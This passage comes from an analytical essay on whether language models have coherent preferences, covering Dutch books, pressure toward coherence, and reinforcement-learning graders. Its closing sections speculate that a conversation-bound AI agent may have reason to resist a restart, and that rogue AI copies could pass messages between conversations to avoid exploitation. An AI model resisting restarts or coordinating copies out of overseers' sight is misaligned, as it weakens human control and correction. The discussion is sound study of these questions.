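Rankings with a total probability of 0.6 put A above B, rankings with the same total put B above C, and rankings with the same total put C above A. If the model always gives the most likely answer, its preferences are cyclic and a trader can charge it for each swap. Every ranking in the table is transitive, but the model follows the majority on each pair separately, which can produce a cycle. Election theorists have known about this problem for centuries. If the model picks answers at random instead, two rankings are enough to produce a cycle some of the time.

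Goldstein constructs a Dutch book in the same way. A and B can't both be true, and the model considers three sets of probabilities for them.

| Weight | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

The model's most likely answers are 30% for A, 40% for B and 30% for "A or B". It will therefore pay $30 for a $100 bet on A and $40 for a $100 bet on B, and sell a $100 bet on "A or B" for $30. It loses $40 whatever happens. A person with the same uncertainty could avoid this loss by averaging the possible answers, which gives 21%, 25% and 46%.

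The argument works only if the model's probabilities for different sentences fit together according to what the sentences mean and remain spread over several rankings. Goldstein defends the second condition by pointing out that training rewards a model for predicting varied text and discourages extreme confidence.

The newer evidence gives the argument some support, since Chawla and colleagues propose that a cycle made of transitive rankings explains their data. But "never" is too strong. A single ranking best described Gemma 4 31B's choices in the car dilemmas, and the models Buchanan and Foster tested were almost perfectly transitive. Qwen3-4B's near-certain answers in the audit also count against the second assumption. Goldstein treats training by human feedback as irrelevant, but rewarding a model for its choices does less to keep its probabilities spread out than training it only to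 predict text.

Current models can also reason in writing before they answer. Once a model has written out the average of its three estimates for A, "21%" becomes by far the most likely answer. The model is then doing the calculation by predicting words, so the two don't compete. Written reasoning doesn't guarantee coherence, since the model could reason differently on another occasion, but it removes the barrier Goldstein describes whenever the model does the calculation correctly.

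Goldstein also accepts that a model could stay coherent if all the questions come up in a single conversation, because it can see its earlier answers and choose later ones to fit. For example, someone who has just read that A is 30% likely and B is 40% likely can work out the answer for "A or B". Goldstein compares this to resolute choice and suggests that each conversation may create its own agent, whose preferences depend on how it answered the first few questions. A model could therefore be coherent within every conversation but have different preferences in each.

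### The pressure to reform

Even if today's models are incoherent, they may not stay that way. Grace describes three ways incoherence could disappear: an agent could notice that its preferences conflict and change them, its designers could select for coherence, or coherent agents could outcompete incoherent ones.

Grace uses this to answer Shah's point that even a twitching robot maximizes some utility function. The robot may have real preferences that its movements don't serve. If it can notice this and change, it has a reason to do so. She compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy there, while the other can't agree where to go. Their cars look the same from outside, but only the second couple has a reason to drive off once they agree.

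In another of her examples, an assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then saves $1 by limiting the membership to evenings. The user now pays $6 for a membership that excludes mornings. If the assistant cares only about the user's money and the quality of the membership, it has wasted $1 a week.

Grace expects reform to leave an agent much like it was, but less wasteful. An agent that is indifferent to trading anywhere from 10 to 15 blue balls for a red ball will probably settle on a rate like 12. It is very unlikely to start wanting an elaborate sequence of trades for its own sake. Waste also makes an agent less effective, so she thinks reform usually makes agents more goal-directed. A company that alternates between three chief executives with different plans gets less done than one that keeps just one of them.

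As Grace says, the argument is persuasive about direction but not strength. People still make the choices in the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. She also doubts that the argument applies to a system with no preferences beyond a tendency to behave in certain ways, though the system's makers may still want to fix it.

An agent with order-dependent preferences has an incentive to change them only if it expects to lose more by keeping them than by changing them. The loss from keeping them will often be small. Suppose the order of two options can change the agent's choice only when their values differ by less than 0.1. Over a thousand choices, the agent would lose less than 100, and probably much less, because the order will sometimes favour the better option. Removing the effect could require more memory, or considering every choice again in the opposite order,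 which would double the work of deciding.

Exploiters may also be rare, because a trader has to know which questions affect the agent. Competition also limits what a trader can take. If several traders will swap tea for coffee, they have reason to undercut each other's fees, so an agent that keeps changing its mind loses only what the swaps cost to carry out. But competition doesn't protect an agent that wastes its own time or deals with a single seller.

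Exploiting an AI model can be more profitable than exploiting a person because millions of copies share the same weaknesses. Someone who found a sequence of questions that lowered the price one copy would accept could use it on all of them, whereas learning how to confuse one customer reveals little about the next. The number of copies also makes a repair worthwhile, since the developer could correct all of them at once.

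### What training would penalize

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This can reduce incoherence even if the model doesn't detect it, but only where the incoherence affects the score.

If a question has one right answer and a model's answer changes with the order of the options, the model is wrong in at least one order. Training that presents both orders will therefore reward the model for ignoring the order. This applies to the long lists in *Overwhelmed by Choice*, to many of the questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, and to beliefs about outside facts, such as the coin in the closed box, when the grader knows the answer.

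Training would not remove other order effects. If a user likes tea and coffee equally, an assistant gets the same score for buying either, even if it strongly prefers whichever it considered last. It loses points only if it pays to swap one for the other. Training might then teach it to refuse paid swaps without giving it a fixed preference between the drinks. If the grader scores a whole series of trades, the assistant could learn a resolute policy, which keeps to an earlier choice even though the underlying preference still changes.

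What counts as a whole series depends on how the designers divide up the work. Suppose an assistant buys a concert ticket for $50 after a conversation about the band, then sells it for $40 in a separate conversation about traffic. A grader that checks only whether each decision suited its conversation could give both full marks and miss the $10 loss, which shows up only in the user's bank account.

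The grader may have order effects too. If it favours the first of two answers, randomizing their order gives each the same advantage on average. Randomizing won't help if an earlier part of the conversation changes the grader's evaluation the same way it changes the model's. The grader would then reward the model for sharing its order dependence. Current graders often reverse their verdicts when the order changes, so this is a practical concern wherever developers use them to score answers for which there is no agreed standard.

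Designers can also train for coherence directly. Buchanan and Foster trained an open-weight model to follow a chosen utility function, and its choices between investments closely matched the attitude to risk they had specified. Designers could also vary the order of the options and of the questions before them during training, and penalize any departure from that function. This would produce an expected utility maximizer, at least for the choices the training covered, but it wouldn't show that capable systems become expected utility maximizers without being trained to.

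### Minds with more than one ranking

A capable system could instead settle into a lasting arrangement of several preference rankings, which Chawla and colleagues call a "parliament of thoughts". Language models learn from text by millions of people with incompatible values, and then from the feedback of many annotators who may apply different standards. On this view, several perspectives remain in the model and their combined influence produces each answer. This fits Goldstein's suggestion that each conversation creates an agent, since the first few answers could determine which perspective has the most influence on the rest.

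Goldstein draws some practical conclusions. People might be able to take resources from a rogue AI by offering it trades in separate conversations. Short conversations may be safer than long ones, because preferences have less time to settle. But an agent that exists only within one conversation can't expect its successor to share its goals, so it may have more reason to resist a restart than an agent whose preferences belong to the underlying model.

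The plan to exploit a rogue AI could easily fail. An AI that can keep records of its trades, or pass messages between conversations, could give its copies the shared history that Goldstein says protects it from exploitation within a single conversation. The plan also requires the copies to have different preferences, and the evidence suggests that many models rank very different options nearly the same way every time.

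Where the copies disagree, a trader could profit from the differences between them even if each copy is coherent by itself. Christensen and his wife were in the same position when each accepted a fair bet on the weather and together they were certain to lose a dollar. Training that scores each conversation separately would not reward the copies for agreeing, although the company that runs them would have a reason to want agreement because it bears all their losses.
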